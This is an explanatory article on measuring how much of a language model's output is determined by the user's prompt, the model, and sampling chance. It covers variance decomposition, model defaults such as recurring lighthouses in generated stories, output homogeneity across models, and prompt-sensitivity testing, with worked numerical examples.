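# Measuring how much of an AI model's output is determined by the user and how much by the model

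## What shapes an output, and which question to ask about it

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that produces text in response to text. A person types a request, perhaps pastes in a document, and gets back a letter, an essay, computer code or a poem. Part of that result comes from the person and part from the model, and several groups now have reason to ask for the proportions. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) mentions universities that have to judge students' work and the dispute over whether copyright can cover a text that somebody made with AI.

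Researchers measure the user's contribution to a text in several ways, and the results for the same text can differ widely, often because they measure different things. To tell what a result measures, readers need to know roughly how a model produces a text and what besides the request affects it.

### How a model turns a prompt into text

The prompt is everything the user gives the model for one response, including pasted text. Software first cuts it into tokens, such as words or pieces of words (OpenAI's *Model Spec*, 2025). From these tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the next position, with the added token as part of its input. This repeats until the program picks a token that marks the end.

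Let x be the prompt and y a complete reply consisting of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ. The probability of the reply is the product of the steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", so each prompt has a distribution of possible replies. The text on the screen is one random draw from that distribution, and drawing it is called sampling.

The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as a text gets longer. If a poem has 100 tokens and the model picked each one with probability one half, the whole poem had a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. The same request would then almost never produce the same poem twice, even if all the poems it produced were much alike.

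A setting called temperature, T, makes the draw more or less predictable. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose that after the words "The lighthouse" only three tokens are possible: "stands" with a probability of 50 percent, "keeps" with 30 percent and "waits" with 20 percent. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 65.8, 23.7 and 10.5 percent, and at T = 2 they become 41.5, 32.2 and 26.3 percent. At T = 0 the program always takes the most likely token.

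Even then some chance remains. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces it mainly to server traffic. A provider processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size can change the order in which the chips add numbers, and because computers round as they add, the order can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text then changes too. Some providers have also removed the temperature setting. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, written for developers who use models through its service, temperature has no effect on that Anthropic model.

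Many current models generate reasoning before the answer, and OpenAI shows users at most a summary of it. The program samples this hidden text token by token too, so two runs of the same prompt can diverge before the first visible word. The hidden reasoning also makes p(y | x) harder to calculate for the visible answer alone, because many lines of reasoning could have led to that answer.

### What else goes into the result

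The notation p(y | x) doesn't show that the probabilities also depend on the model itself and on text that other people have given it.

One such text is the system prompt, the instructions from the company that deploys the model. OpenAI distinguishes system messages, which it adds itself, from developer messages, which come from the firm behind an application. The term "system prompt" covers both. Users may not know that either exists. When a developer's instruction conflicts with a user's, the model is supposed to follow the developer's. If a children's publisher has told the model to keep everything cheerful, a user who asks for a gloomy poem may get a cheerful one and have no way to find out why.

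The product around the model also shapes the output. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists custom instructions, memory, monitoring and policy enforcement among the layers that users encounter along with the model. A search tool puts web pages written by third parties into the conversation. Some image generators rewrite the request before the model receives it. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the software shortens it, perhaps without the user's knowledge, so an early instruction may no longer be in the input. The influence of memory is hard to attribute because the stored facts often come from the user, but from another day and for another purpose.

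Training sets the model's internal numbers and, through them, every probability it computes. Some effects of training are deliberate. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and states that the document directly shapes what Claude does. Other effects look like accidents. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sent five bare requests, such as "Write a story", a thousand times each to each of four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Of the 20,000 stories, 51.2 percent contained a lighthouse and 26.5 percent a character named Elias. The name appeared about 900 times as often per word as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels.

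The Allen Institute publishes the training data of its model, OLMo 3, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source there. They searched the stories in its post-training data, which is used to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, for eleven telltale words, including "Elias", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker". Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories contained any of them. The share was 3.0 percent in the stage where the model learns to imitate sample answers, and 8.0 and 10.9 percent in the two later stages, which train on preferences and on rewards. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that the later stages may favour harmless stories over ones with adult content or copyrighted characters.

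Experiments that compare models seldom separate these influences. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models and acknowledge that their "model" factor includes training, default settings, any system prompts and the servers. A figure for "the model's share" therefore covers everything the provider supplied.

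Users can also shape an output in ways other than writing the prompt. If someone has the model produce twenty poems and keeps one, p(y | x) does not account for that choice.

### Defaults, and a poem about a lighthouse

Take the request "Write a short poem about a lighthouse", and suppose that the model returns these lines, invented here as an example:

> The lighthouse stands where waters roar,
> Its light a promise to the shore;
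> The keeper climbs, as keepers do,
> And guides the weary sailors through.

The user fixed rather little of this.

| Feature | In the poem | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of text | a poem | prompt |
| Topic | a lighthouse | prompt |
| Language | English | prompt, by implication |
| Length | four lines | prompt in part: "short" would also allow two lines or fourteen |
| Stanza and rhyme | one quatrain, rhymed in pairs | default |
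| Metre | iambic, four beats to the line | default |
| People | a keeper and some sailors | default |
| Mood | reassuring | default |
| Exact words | "a promise to the shore" | default and sampling |

A default is what the model does on a point that the prompt leaves open. OpenAI uses the word for planned behaviour, a "best guess" for when nobody has stated a preference. The rhymes and the keeper are also defaults, though probably no policy document mentions them.

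Studies of large numbers of poems show how strong these habits are. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected 1.13 million poems from 16 open-weight models, across 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40 percent of its poems, whatever the subject. Models of the Ministral 3 family opened 16.8 percent of theirs with "in twilight's hush". In *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?*, Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024) found that 66.8 percent of GPT-3.5's stanzas and 59.6 percent of GPT-4's had four lines, compared with 16.7 percent of stanzas in a sample of poems by people.

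The models can produce more variety than this, but they rarely do in response to a short request. In the same million poems, each model rhymed between 3,794 and 6,929 different words within two lines of each other.

How readily models drop a default when instructed to has changed over the years. *Bits of Grass* (2023) describes attempts to get early GPT models to write poems in the style of Walt Whitman, who is known for free verse. Most of the poems came out in rhymed four-line stanzas, and most still did after the user had pointed this out and asked for something else. When told to list ideas without titles or colons, the 12 newer models tested by Haase and colleagues left colons out of 99.99 percent of the ideas. The ideas also became more alike, although nobody had requested this, so an instruction about one feature can also change the default for another.

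A model's defaults can also change when the user has changed nothing. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks, including travel advice, and tests prompts that state only ten at a time. In 41.1 percent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. The figure was 70.7 percent for formatting requirements and 22.9 percent for conditional ones, such as warning about bad weather. After a model update, however, drops of more than 20 percent in how often a requirement was met were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48 percent less likely than the May version to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. A measurement of what the user left to the model therefore applies only to the version tested.

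### Why a measure needs a baseline and a feature

The table credits the user with the topic. But about half of the stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected had a lighthouse in them without anyone asking for one. Whoever asks one of those models for a lighthouse story raises the chance of a lighthouse from roughly 51 percent to nearly 100. Whoever asks for a story about a tannery presumably raises the chance of a tannery from almost nothing to nearly 100. Both users named their topic and both got it, yet the second request made about twice the difference. (The count is for stories, and the rate for poems may be another.)

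Telling the two cases apart required a baseline, the alternative against which one measures influence. Here the baseline was a bare request with no topic, but it could also be another user's prompt. Compared with a request for a poem about a bicycle, the lighthouse request accounts for the lighthouse almost entirely. One can also keep the prompt and change the model to find out what this model in particular contributed.

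Comparing models can miss habits that all of them share. Gemma 3 models use the word "plea" in 26 to 53 percent of their poems, and no other model that Matthews and Hamilton tested does so in more than 2 percent, so switching models makes it clear that the word comes from the model. "Light" is frequent in poems by all 16 models, so switching models changes its frequency much less, which could be misread as a sign that the model has little to do with it. Comparing models' poems with human ones can reveal shared habits, which is how Walsh and colleagues found the four-line stanzas. But their human sample leans towards prestigious and canonical verse, so a habit that sets models apart from it, such as rhyming, may well be one the user shares.

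The other choice is which feature of the output to measure: its topic, its style, the facts in it or its exact words. In the lighthouse poem, the user settled the topic and almost none of the wording. When Haase and colleagues asked for unusual uses of a plastic bottle in ten differently worded prompts, the prompt accounted for 36 percent of the differences in how original the ideas were, but 4 percent of the differences in how many ideas came back. Neither figure is "the user's share" in general. A claim that users determine some percentage of an output cannot be checked without a stated feature and baseline.

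### Four questions

"How much did the user determine?" can mean at least four things, and the lighthouse poem gets a different answer under each.

The question of how much the user determines can mean how much outputs vary with the prompt, which is a question about many outputs. Researchers collect repeated replies to different prompts from different models and calculate variance shares, the fraction of the variation associated with each factor. If a thousand people ask for short poems on a thousand subjects, the subject will follow the prompt nearly every time, while the stanza form will hardly change. Some of the variation may also come from accidents of phrasing, which prompt sensitivity tests measure by rewording a prompt without changing its meaning.

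The question can also be whether the user can get what they want. The answer depends on the user's goal and on what happens when they try again. Steerability tests give users a target and measure how close they come, while theoretical work studies the reachable set, which is all the outputs that some permitted sequence of prompts can produce. A user can have a lot of control over something that varies little between prompts. The ten prompts about the plastic bottle had little effect on the number of ideas, but none of them asked for a particular number, and a user who wanted seven could have said so. An output can also vary a great deal with the prompt without the user being able to control it, as would happen if the poem switched between rhymed and free verse whenever somebody added a comma to the request.

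A third meaning is how much a single output depends on its prompt. Xie and colleagues compare the text's probability with and without the prompt to calculate a human contribution ratio, the fraction by which knowing the prompt lowers the text's surprisal (minus the logarithm of its probability). Attribution methods go further and estimate which parts of the prompt mattered. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the ratio tended to be highest when models polished existing poems, lower when they wrote poems from a summary, and lowest when they wrote from a title alone. The lighthouse request belongs near the low end, with the titles. The ratio does not measure whether users get what they want. Someone who wanted a rhymed, comforting quatrain with a keeper in it got all of that from the lighthouse request, mostly through the model's defaults. Another user might paste in four lines of their own, ask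 for livelier rhymes, and get the lines back with only the commas changed. That output depends almost entirely on the prompt, but the user did not get what they asked for.

The last question is who should answer for the output, which no measurement settles. The closest measure is a causal share, a number for how much one party's input made a difference to an outcome, but it does not assign praise or blame. Suppose the poem had a fifth line giving the lighthouse three red flashes, when the real one shows two white ones, and a harbour office printed the poem in its guide for visiting boats. The user who asked for the poem did not determine the flashes in any of the earlier senses, because the prompt never mentioned them and the user was not aiming for them. If a skipper then ran aground, the harbour office could still be held responsible for not having checked the poem.

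## Splitting the differences among outputs between prompt, model and chance

Researchers usually run the same set of prompts many times on each of several models. They then use a statistical method, analysis of variance, to work out how much of the variation in outputs is associated with the prompt, how much with the model and how much with neither. Geneticists and language testers used this method for decades before language models existed, and some of their disputes about how to interpret its results apply here too.

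### The procedure

1. Choose the prompts. The result will hold for requests like these, so they should resemble the requests that the claim is about.
2. Choose the models and record their exact versions.
3. Give every prompt to every model many times, each time in a new conversation and with the same settings.
4. Score one feature of each output as a number, for example its formality from 0 to 10.
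5. Fit a mixed-effects model, a statistical model that treats these prompts and AI models as draws from larger groups of prompts and AI models.
6. Report the variance share of each factor, along with the average score of every pairing.

The statistical model breaks each score into five parts:

score = mean + model + prompt + interaction + residual

The mean is the average of all scores. The model term is the difference between one model's average and that mean, and the prompt term is the same difference for one prompt. Adding these three parts gives a predicted score for each pairing of a model and a prompt. The interaction is the difference between the pairing's actual average and this prediction. If it isn't zero, the prompt affects this model differently than it affects the others. The residual is the difference between a single output's score and the average of its pairing, and it comes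 mostly from sampling.

The variance of a term is the average of its squared values. Dividing it by the sum of all four variances gives the variance share:

prompt share = V(prompt) / [V(model) + V(prompt) + V(interaction) + V(residual)]

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) provides code for a similar analysis in the statistics language R. For the design above, the formula would be `score ~ 1 + (1|model) + (1|prompt) + (1|model:prompt)`, and the software adds the residual automatically.

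### A worked case

Suppose a tenant wants a letter to the landlord about a broken boiler. The casual prompt is "can you write to my landlord, boiler's dead again", and the formal one is "Please draft a letter to my landlord regarding the defective boiler". Two models each write many letters from both prompts, and the letters have these average formality scores:

| | Casual prompt | Formal prompt | Model's average |
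|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Model B | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Prompt's average | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Within each pairing, the scores of single letters scatter around the average with a variance of 1.

Both models average 5, so the model variance is 0. The casual prompt averages 3 and the formal one 7, which are 2 below and 2 above the mean, so the prompt variance is 4. If only the prompt mattered, both models would score 3 under the casual prompt and 7 under the formal one. Each of the four actual scores differs from these values by 1, so the interaction variance is 1. Adding the sampling variance of 1 gives a total of 6. The prompt accounts for 4/6 of the total, or 67 percent, interaction and chance for 17 percent each, and the model for none.

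If the experimenter replaces the formal prompt with a paraphrase of the casual one, such as "could you message my landlord, the boiler's packed up again", model A scores 2 under both prompts and model B scores 4 under both. The overall mean is 3, the models lie 1 below and 1 above it, and both prompts have the same average score. The prompt share is now 0 percent, and the model and chance shares are 50 percent each. The models and the task are the same as before, so the shares changed only because the experimenter chose different prompts.

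These percentages describe the two models and two prompts in the experiment. Gelman's *Analysis of variance* (2005) calls such figures finite-population variances and distinguishes them from superpopulation variances, which concern new members of the same groups. Mixed-effects software normally estimates the superpopulation kind. For the first set of scores, it would give about 70 percent for the prompt, 20 for interaction, 10 for chance and 0 for the model. For the second, it would give 67 percent for the model and 33 for chance. The two kinds of figure converge as the number of prompts and models grows, but a report should state which kind it gives. Two prompts are also far too few to support a statement about prompts in general. According to Gelman's rejoinder to comments on the paper, superpopulation variances are inherently difficult to estimate even when a factor has five levels.

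### Twelve models and a plastic bottle

Haase and colleagues applied the procedure to a real task in December 2025. They gave each of the ten plastic-bottle prompts mentioned earlier to each of 12 models 100 times, which produced 12,000 replies containing more than half a million ideas. An automatic scorer rated each idea's originality from 1 to 5, and each reply's score was the average of its ideas' ratings. The second feature was the number of ideas in the reply, which psychologists call fluency.

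| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Interaction | 12% | 11% |
| Chance | 11% | 34% |

One of the ten prompts was a baseline. Five used a recognised prompting technique, such as giving an example or telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet. The other four made minor changes: a rephrasing, a different order, a formatting rule and a few typing errors.

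Most of the prompt's 36 percent share comes from three of the ten prompts. Average originality was 3.49 for the baseline. It rose to 3.89 with the creative persona, to 3.88 with a prompt that told the model to go through fields such as art and survival, and to 3.81 with one that warned against generic ideas. The other six prompts averaged between 3.46 and 3.63. Recalculating the shares from the published averages for only the baseline and the four minor changes gives about 10 percent for the prompt and 66 percent for the model. The prompt's share of originality could therefore be reported as 36 or 10 percent from the same data, depending on which prompts count as typical.

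The prompt's 4 percent share for the number of ideas is even easier to misread, because a large effect can have a small share when something else varies more. The persona prompt cut the average reply from 58 ideas to 20, but the models differed far more, with Mistral Nemo averaging 11 ideas per reply and GPT 5.2 averaging 158.

No prompt asked for a particular number of ideas, so the experiment measured how many each model lists by default. If half of the prompts had asked for ten ideas and the other half for fifty, the prompt share would presumably have been much larger. Haase and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that they used only one object in one creative task. They expect different shares for coding or mathematics. Longer ideas also tended to get higher originality scores (a correlation of 0.35), although the ranking of the models held up after a correction for length.

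In other work, the shares differ just as much from one feature to the next. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), language models from several providers scored the same set of calls on a range of traits, with the text of the calls as the user's input. The paper attributes 34.4 percent of the variation in scores to differences between the calls, averaged over all traits. The figure was 4 percent for a measure of how specific the language was and 13 percent for integrity, so integrity scores from a single model would have revealed more about the model than about the calls.

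### Too few samples, prompts or models

Many experiments take only one output per pairing. If the tenant's experiment with the casual prompt and its paraphrase had done so, each of the four scores would include the chance deviation of one letter, with no second letter from which to estimate the size of such deviations. On average, the estimated variances would be 1.25 for the model, 0.25 for the prompt and 0.25 for interaction, with none attributed to chance. These correspond to a prompt share of 14 percent, when the true share is 0.

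More samples shrink the error. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) explains that a simple decomposition treats each pairing's average as exact, although the average still contains noise whose variance equals the sampling variance divided by the number of samples. With 100 letters per pairing, the spurious prompt variance of 0.25 would fall to 0.0025. A mixed-effects model also corrects for the noise, but it needs repeated samples.

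Even a mixed-effects model cannot separate interaction from chance when there is only one output per pairing of prompt and model. Anand (2026) makes this point in *Ask Which, Not How Good* about benchmarks in which one language model grades the answers of others. Its audit of 628 papers found that fewer than a quarter stated whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once. The 32.2 percent residual in *Same Text, Different Numbers* has the same ambiguity, because it combines everything that neither the call nor the provider explains on its own. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests how rewording affects the accuracy of models' answers, treats its prompt component as an upper bound because that component may include run-to-run variation.

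Repeated requests can also return copies of a stored reply instead of new outputs. When Anand first sent the same grading requests three times, 99.8 percent of the repeated cases came back identical to the last byte, because the service that passed the requests to the models had stored the first reply and kept returning it. Anand noticed because each reply carried an identification number. An experimenter who missed this would have concluded that chance plays no part in the output.

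Repeating one prompt on one model measures only chance. Kishore illustrates this with simulated data in which three models grade learners' requests using four versions of the same instructions. Agreement among five repeats of any one combination was between 0.91 and 0.94, where 1 is full agreement. The reliability of a single grade was only 0.74 once Kishore also counted differences between models and wordings as error. Likewise, a user who regenerates a reply five times and gets much the same text learns that chance matters little for that prompt, but not whether the prompt or the model accounts for what the text is like.

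The number of prompts and models also limits precision, and more repeats can't make up for having too few of either. Haase and colleagues give an interval of 35.8 to 37.1 percent for the prompt's share of originality, but they calculated it by resampling the replies within each pairing, so it doesn't account for chance in the choice of prompts. If their ten prompts were a random draw from a normally distributed population, the prompt variance in that population could plausibly be anything from half to three times the estimate. In Kishore's simulation, which used only four prompts, the estimated prompt variance was 0.053, with a 95 percent interval of 0.016 to 0.996.

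A firm that uses only three particular models can avoid this problem by treating them as fixed, as Kishore recommends when nobody intends to generalise. The result then applies only to those three models.

### When prompt and model interact

Suppose that one of model A's letters under the formal prompt scores exactly 8, and the tenant asks how much of its formality came from the prompt. The baseline is model B with the casual prompt, which averages 4. If we change the prompt first, the score rises from 4 to 6, and changing the model then raises it to 8, so the prompt and the model contribute 2 points each. If we change the model first, the score falls from 4 to 2, and the formal prompt then raises it to 8, so the prompt contributes 6 points and the model minus 2. Nothing in the scores makes one order better than the other. The order would be irrelevant only if changing the prompt changed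 the score by the same amount for both models.

Lewontin made the general objection, about genes and environments, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006). If two men lay bricks for the same wall, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks, but if one only mixes mortar for the other, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick makes no sense. Researchers could not divide a person's height between genes and environment, so they divided the differences in height within a population instead. Lewontin complained that they had changed the subject almost without noticing. Similarly, a prompt share of 67 percent describes the differences among many letters, and does not mean that the tenant's prompt produced two thirds of any one letter.

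The shares also depend on how common each prompt is among users. The worked case gave each prompt equal weight, but suppose that 90 percent of tenants write casually. The two models now differ on average, because B is the more formal one under the casual prompt. The prompt share falls from 67 to 42 percent and the model share rises from 0 to 19 percent, although each model still responds to each prompt as before. A company's "user share" could therefore drop only because its mix of users changed.

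The shares also don't predict what will happen when someone removes one of the causes. The model share in the original case was 0, yet having everyone use the same model would change the total variance. It would rise from 6 to 10 if that model were A, because A reacts more strongly to the prompt, and fall to 2 if it were B. Lewontin showed the same for genes and environments. He warned against using a trait's heritability, the share of its variance due to genetic differences, to infer how much an intervention could change it. A trait with a heritability of 100 percent could still change completely after a simple change in the environment.

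Lewontin instead wanted the norm of reaction, a table or graph that gives the result for every combination of genotype and environment. Nobody can produce one for complex human traits, because nobody can raise the same genotype in several environments. Lewontin therefore had good reason to consider the problem intractable in people, and he even called the simple analysis of variance useless.

Language models don't present this obstacle, because an experimenter can run the same model on any prompt as often as the budget allows. In the table of letter scores above, which is a small norm of reaction, the formal prompt adds 6 points with model A and 2 points with model B. Since the experimenter assigned the prompts, these are causal effects, and they don't depend on how many people write in either style. In Haase and colleagues' table of averages, the persona prompt raised the originality of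 Grok 4.1 from 3.52 to 4.39 and that of Llama 3.3 70B only from 3.39 to 3.51. These figures are more useful to a user of one of those models than the 36 percent is.

The shares are still useful for describing a fixed set of prompts and models. They can show, for example, that the prompt accounted for much more of the variation in originality than in the number of ideas. The chance share also indicates how well a single output represents its prompt, which matters when drawing conclusions from one poem or essay. When the interaction between prompt and model is small, their effects are nearly additive and the shares come closer to describing causes. But Lewontin cautions that interaction often looks small only because the study covered a narrow range of conditions.

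### Habits that the models share

Variance shares don't capture the defaults that all the models have in common, because whatever every model does under every prompt ends up in the mean. To find out how strong these shared defaults are, researchers measure how similar the outputs of different models are and how similar the texts of different users become.

Researchers usually make these comparisons with embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a program computes from a text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists, treated as vectors, is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common.

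In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sent 100 open-ended requests from real users to 25 models, 50 times each. In 79 percent of cases, one model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were almost as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models gave the same nine-word reply to a request for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

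Two replies to the same request share a topic, a language and a format whoever writes them. A similarity of 0.8 between them is therefore less extreme than it looks next to the scores for random pairs of replies, which mostly answered unrelated requests and scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) sought a fairer baseline in the same data by comparing replies to one prompt that expressed different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and another of time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61.2 percent of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some convergence therefore remains, though far less than the comparison with random pairs suggested.

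The ideas in the replies are easier to interpret than the similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time and found a river in 80.5 percent of 750 replies. The figure was 90.2 percent in the data from *Artificial Hivemind*. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared it to a river since Heraclitus. Without human answers to the same request, nobody can tell whether the models' answers are less varied than people's. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

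Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to people and to a broad set of models. They found that the models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did, even after controlling for the structure of the answers. A user who switches to another model for fresh ideas may therefore get less variety than expected.

A larger comparison shows how habits common to the models can make the model's share look small. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) covers 18 models and 279 prompts, with at least 30 replies for each pairing of model and prompt. The average embedding distance was 0.101 between two replies from the same model to the same prompt, 0.176 between replies from different models to the same prompt, and 0.895 between random pairs. If distance here means one minus the cosine similarity, these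 averages convert directly into variance shares. Chance accounts for 11 percent (0.101 of 0.895), the model and its interaction with the prompt for 8 percent (the increase from 0.101 to 0.176), and the prompt for the remaining 80 percent.

The prompt share is much higher than in the plastic-bottle experiment because the prompts were about different subjects, and the embeddings mainly reflect subject matter. The low figure for the model means only that these models differ little from one another. They could still add a lot to what the user wrote, since all 18 may fill in the same missing details in the same way.

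Whether different users' texts become more alike depends on what the users leave to the model. In an experiment reported in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors. Some worked alone, some received metaphors and explanations from an AI model, and some thought of their own metaphor and had the model help only with the explanation. They then measured how close each metaphor was to the average of the others on the same topic.

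The similarity among native speakers' metaphors was 0.421 without AI, 0.457 when AI supplied the ideas and 0.426 when it helped only with the explanation. Non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied without AI, at 0.398, but with AI-supplied ideas their similarity rose to 0.451 and no longer differed detectably from that of native speakers. Writers who used AI only for the explanation kept their ideas distinct, but their wording moved towards a common style, and they became more alike than those who worked without AI when the comparison included the explanations as well as the metaphors.

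Dong and Yakura also tried to reproduce the writers' variety through the prompt alone. They gave three models each participant's age, education, first language and other background details, and had the models write metaphors as that person. Every simulated set was less varied than every human set, including the human set for which AI had supplied the ideas. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3 percent of the diversity of the people who had worked alone.

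## Separating what the user meant from accidents of wording

A large prompt share means that outputs change with the prompt, but not necessarily in the way the user intended. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a language model had to choose which of four animals does not lay eggs: chickens, dogs, frogs or turtles. The model correctly chose dogs, but it chose chickens when the researchers changed "Answers" in the prompt to "ANSWERS".

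A user who had typed those capitals would have caused the wrong answer without intending or foreseeing it, and could hardly use capitals to steer the model on the next question. A variance share still attributes the change to the prompt. Prompt sensitivity tests reword prompts to separate the effects of such accidents from the effects of what people ask for.

### How to run the test

People or a language model can write the rewordings, or a program can add typing errors, extra spaces and line breaks. Someone then has to check that each version keeps the original meaning. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which examines how models choose between protecting living things and protecting objects, used Gemini 3.8 Flash to reword 285 questions. In one, the user can move either a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. The researchers discarded a rewrite if either of two judges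 objected to it, which left 262. They also read 50 rewrites themselves and found no change in meaning.

Other studies include rewordings that change the meaning. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis et al., 2025) used language models to write nine versions of each of 11,469 trivia questions. One original asks at which city the Blue and White Niles meet, and the model correctly answered Khartoum. The new version asks at which "geographical location" they meet, and the model answered "Sudan's confluence". The study counts this as a failure, but the new question no longer asks for a city. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives "stethoscope" as a replacement for "auscultation", which is the act of listening to the body, not the instrument. If an answer changes after an edit like these, the model may have responded to the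 new meaning.

Each wording also needs several replies, or chance can look like an effect of wording. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of answering each question correctly, however the question is phrased. On a 100-question test, its score under any one wording will vary around 80 with a standard deviation of 4 points. If an experimenter tries ten wordings once each, the best and worst scores will differ by about 12 points on average, even though the wording has no effect.

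### Three ways to express the result

If A₁, A₂, …, Aₖ are a model's accuracies under k wordings, the simplest measure is the gap between the best and the worst:

spread = max(A₁, …, Aₖ) − min(A₁, …, Aₖ)

Another measure looks at single questions:

consistency = questions with the same answer under every wording / all questions

Neither works for letters or essays, since two replies are almost never identical. There, researchers can measure the distance D between the embeddings of two replies and subtract what sampling alone produces:

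wording effect = average D (different wordings) − average D (same wording)

Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025), in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, report that the average distance between replies to different wordings was 0.635 for GPT-2 Large and 0.422 for the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo. These distances include the effect of sampling, so they are upper limits on the effect of wording.

Spread and consistency can give opposite impressions of the same model. If a model takes a 100-question test and answers only questions 1 to 50 correctly under one wording and only questions 51 to 100 correctly under another, its accuracy is 50 percent both times. The spread is therefore 0, but every answer has changed, so the consistency is also 0.

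In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (University of Potsdam, 2026), Sadrieh tested four models and found that one wording was rarely the best or the worst for all questions. On average, 54 percent of the variation in results on individual questions came from the interaction between wording and question, meaning that a phrasing that helped with one question hurt with another. On two of the tasks, the figure exceeded 70 percent. These effects largely cancel out in an average score, but they can still change the result for a user who asks only one question.

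### The 2023 result

Much of the concern about prompt sensitivity goes back to *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023). The paper's tool, FormatSpread, searches for the prompt layouts that give the highest and lowest accuracy. It keeps the words the same and changes only details such as capitals, spaces, and the colon after "Passage" or "Answer".

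On one task, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by 76 points between two prompt layouts. This often-cited figure is the most extreme result from a study of 53 tasks and several models. When the researchers tried ten random layouts per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. For GPT-3.5, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions also had substantial spreads. The layout could also change whether LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B scored higher. If one of them led by at least two points under one layout, there was a 14 percent chance that the other led by at least two points under a different layout.

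These numbers show how much accuracy changes with the layout, but not how that compares with the effect of changing the request itself.

### Purpose, articulation and chance

Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, supply that yardstick by varying both the request and its phrasing. They split the variance of a model's answers into three shares:

- Purpose sensitivity is the share that goes with what the user wants to know.
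- Articulation sensitivity is the share that goes with how the user phrases it.
- Model uncertainty is the share that remains when purpose and phrasing are both fixed.

Let v be the number that the model gives as its answer, I the user's purpose and p the exact prompt. With E for an average and Var for a variance, the shares are:

purpose = Var(E[v | I]) / Var(v)

articulation = E[Var(E[v | p] | I)] / Var(v)

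uncertainty = E[Var(v | p)] / Var(v)

The shares of variance due to purpose, articulation and uncertainty add up to one. Suppose that two people ask a model how many trucks they need, one for 150 boxes and the other for 500. With one phrasing the model's average answers are 2 and 6 trucks, and with another they are 4 and 8. Single answers vary around each of these averages with a variance of 2, which is the uncertainty. Across both phrasings, the average is 3 trucks for 150 boxes and 7 for 500, so the purpose variance is 4. Each phrasing's average is 1 above or below the average for its purpose, so the articulation variance is 1. The total variance is 7, of which purpose accounts for 57 percent, articulation for 14 percent and uncertainty for 29 percent.

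Kunievsky and Evans also calculate the part of the explained variation that reflects what the user meant:

meaningful share = purpose / (purpose + articulation)

In the example it is 4/5, or 80 percent.

For answers that are categories and not numbers, such as recommended holiday destinations, they replace variance with entropy, H, which measures how unpredictable an answer is. Purpose sensitivity is then the information that the purpose gives about the answer, and articulation sensitivity is what the phrasing adds to it:

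H(v) = information from purpose + further information from phrasing + H(v | p)

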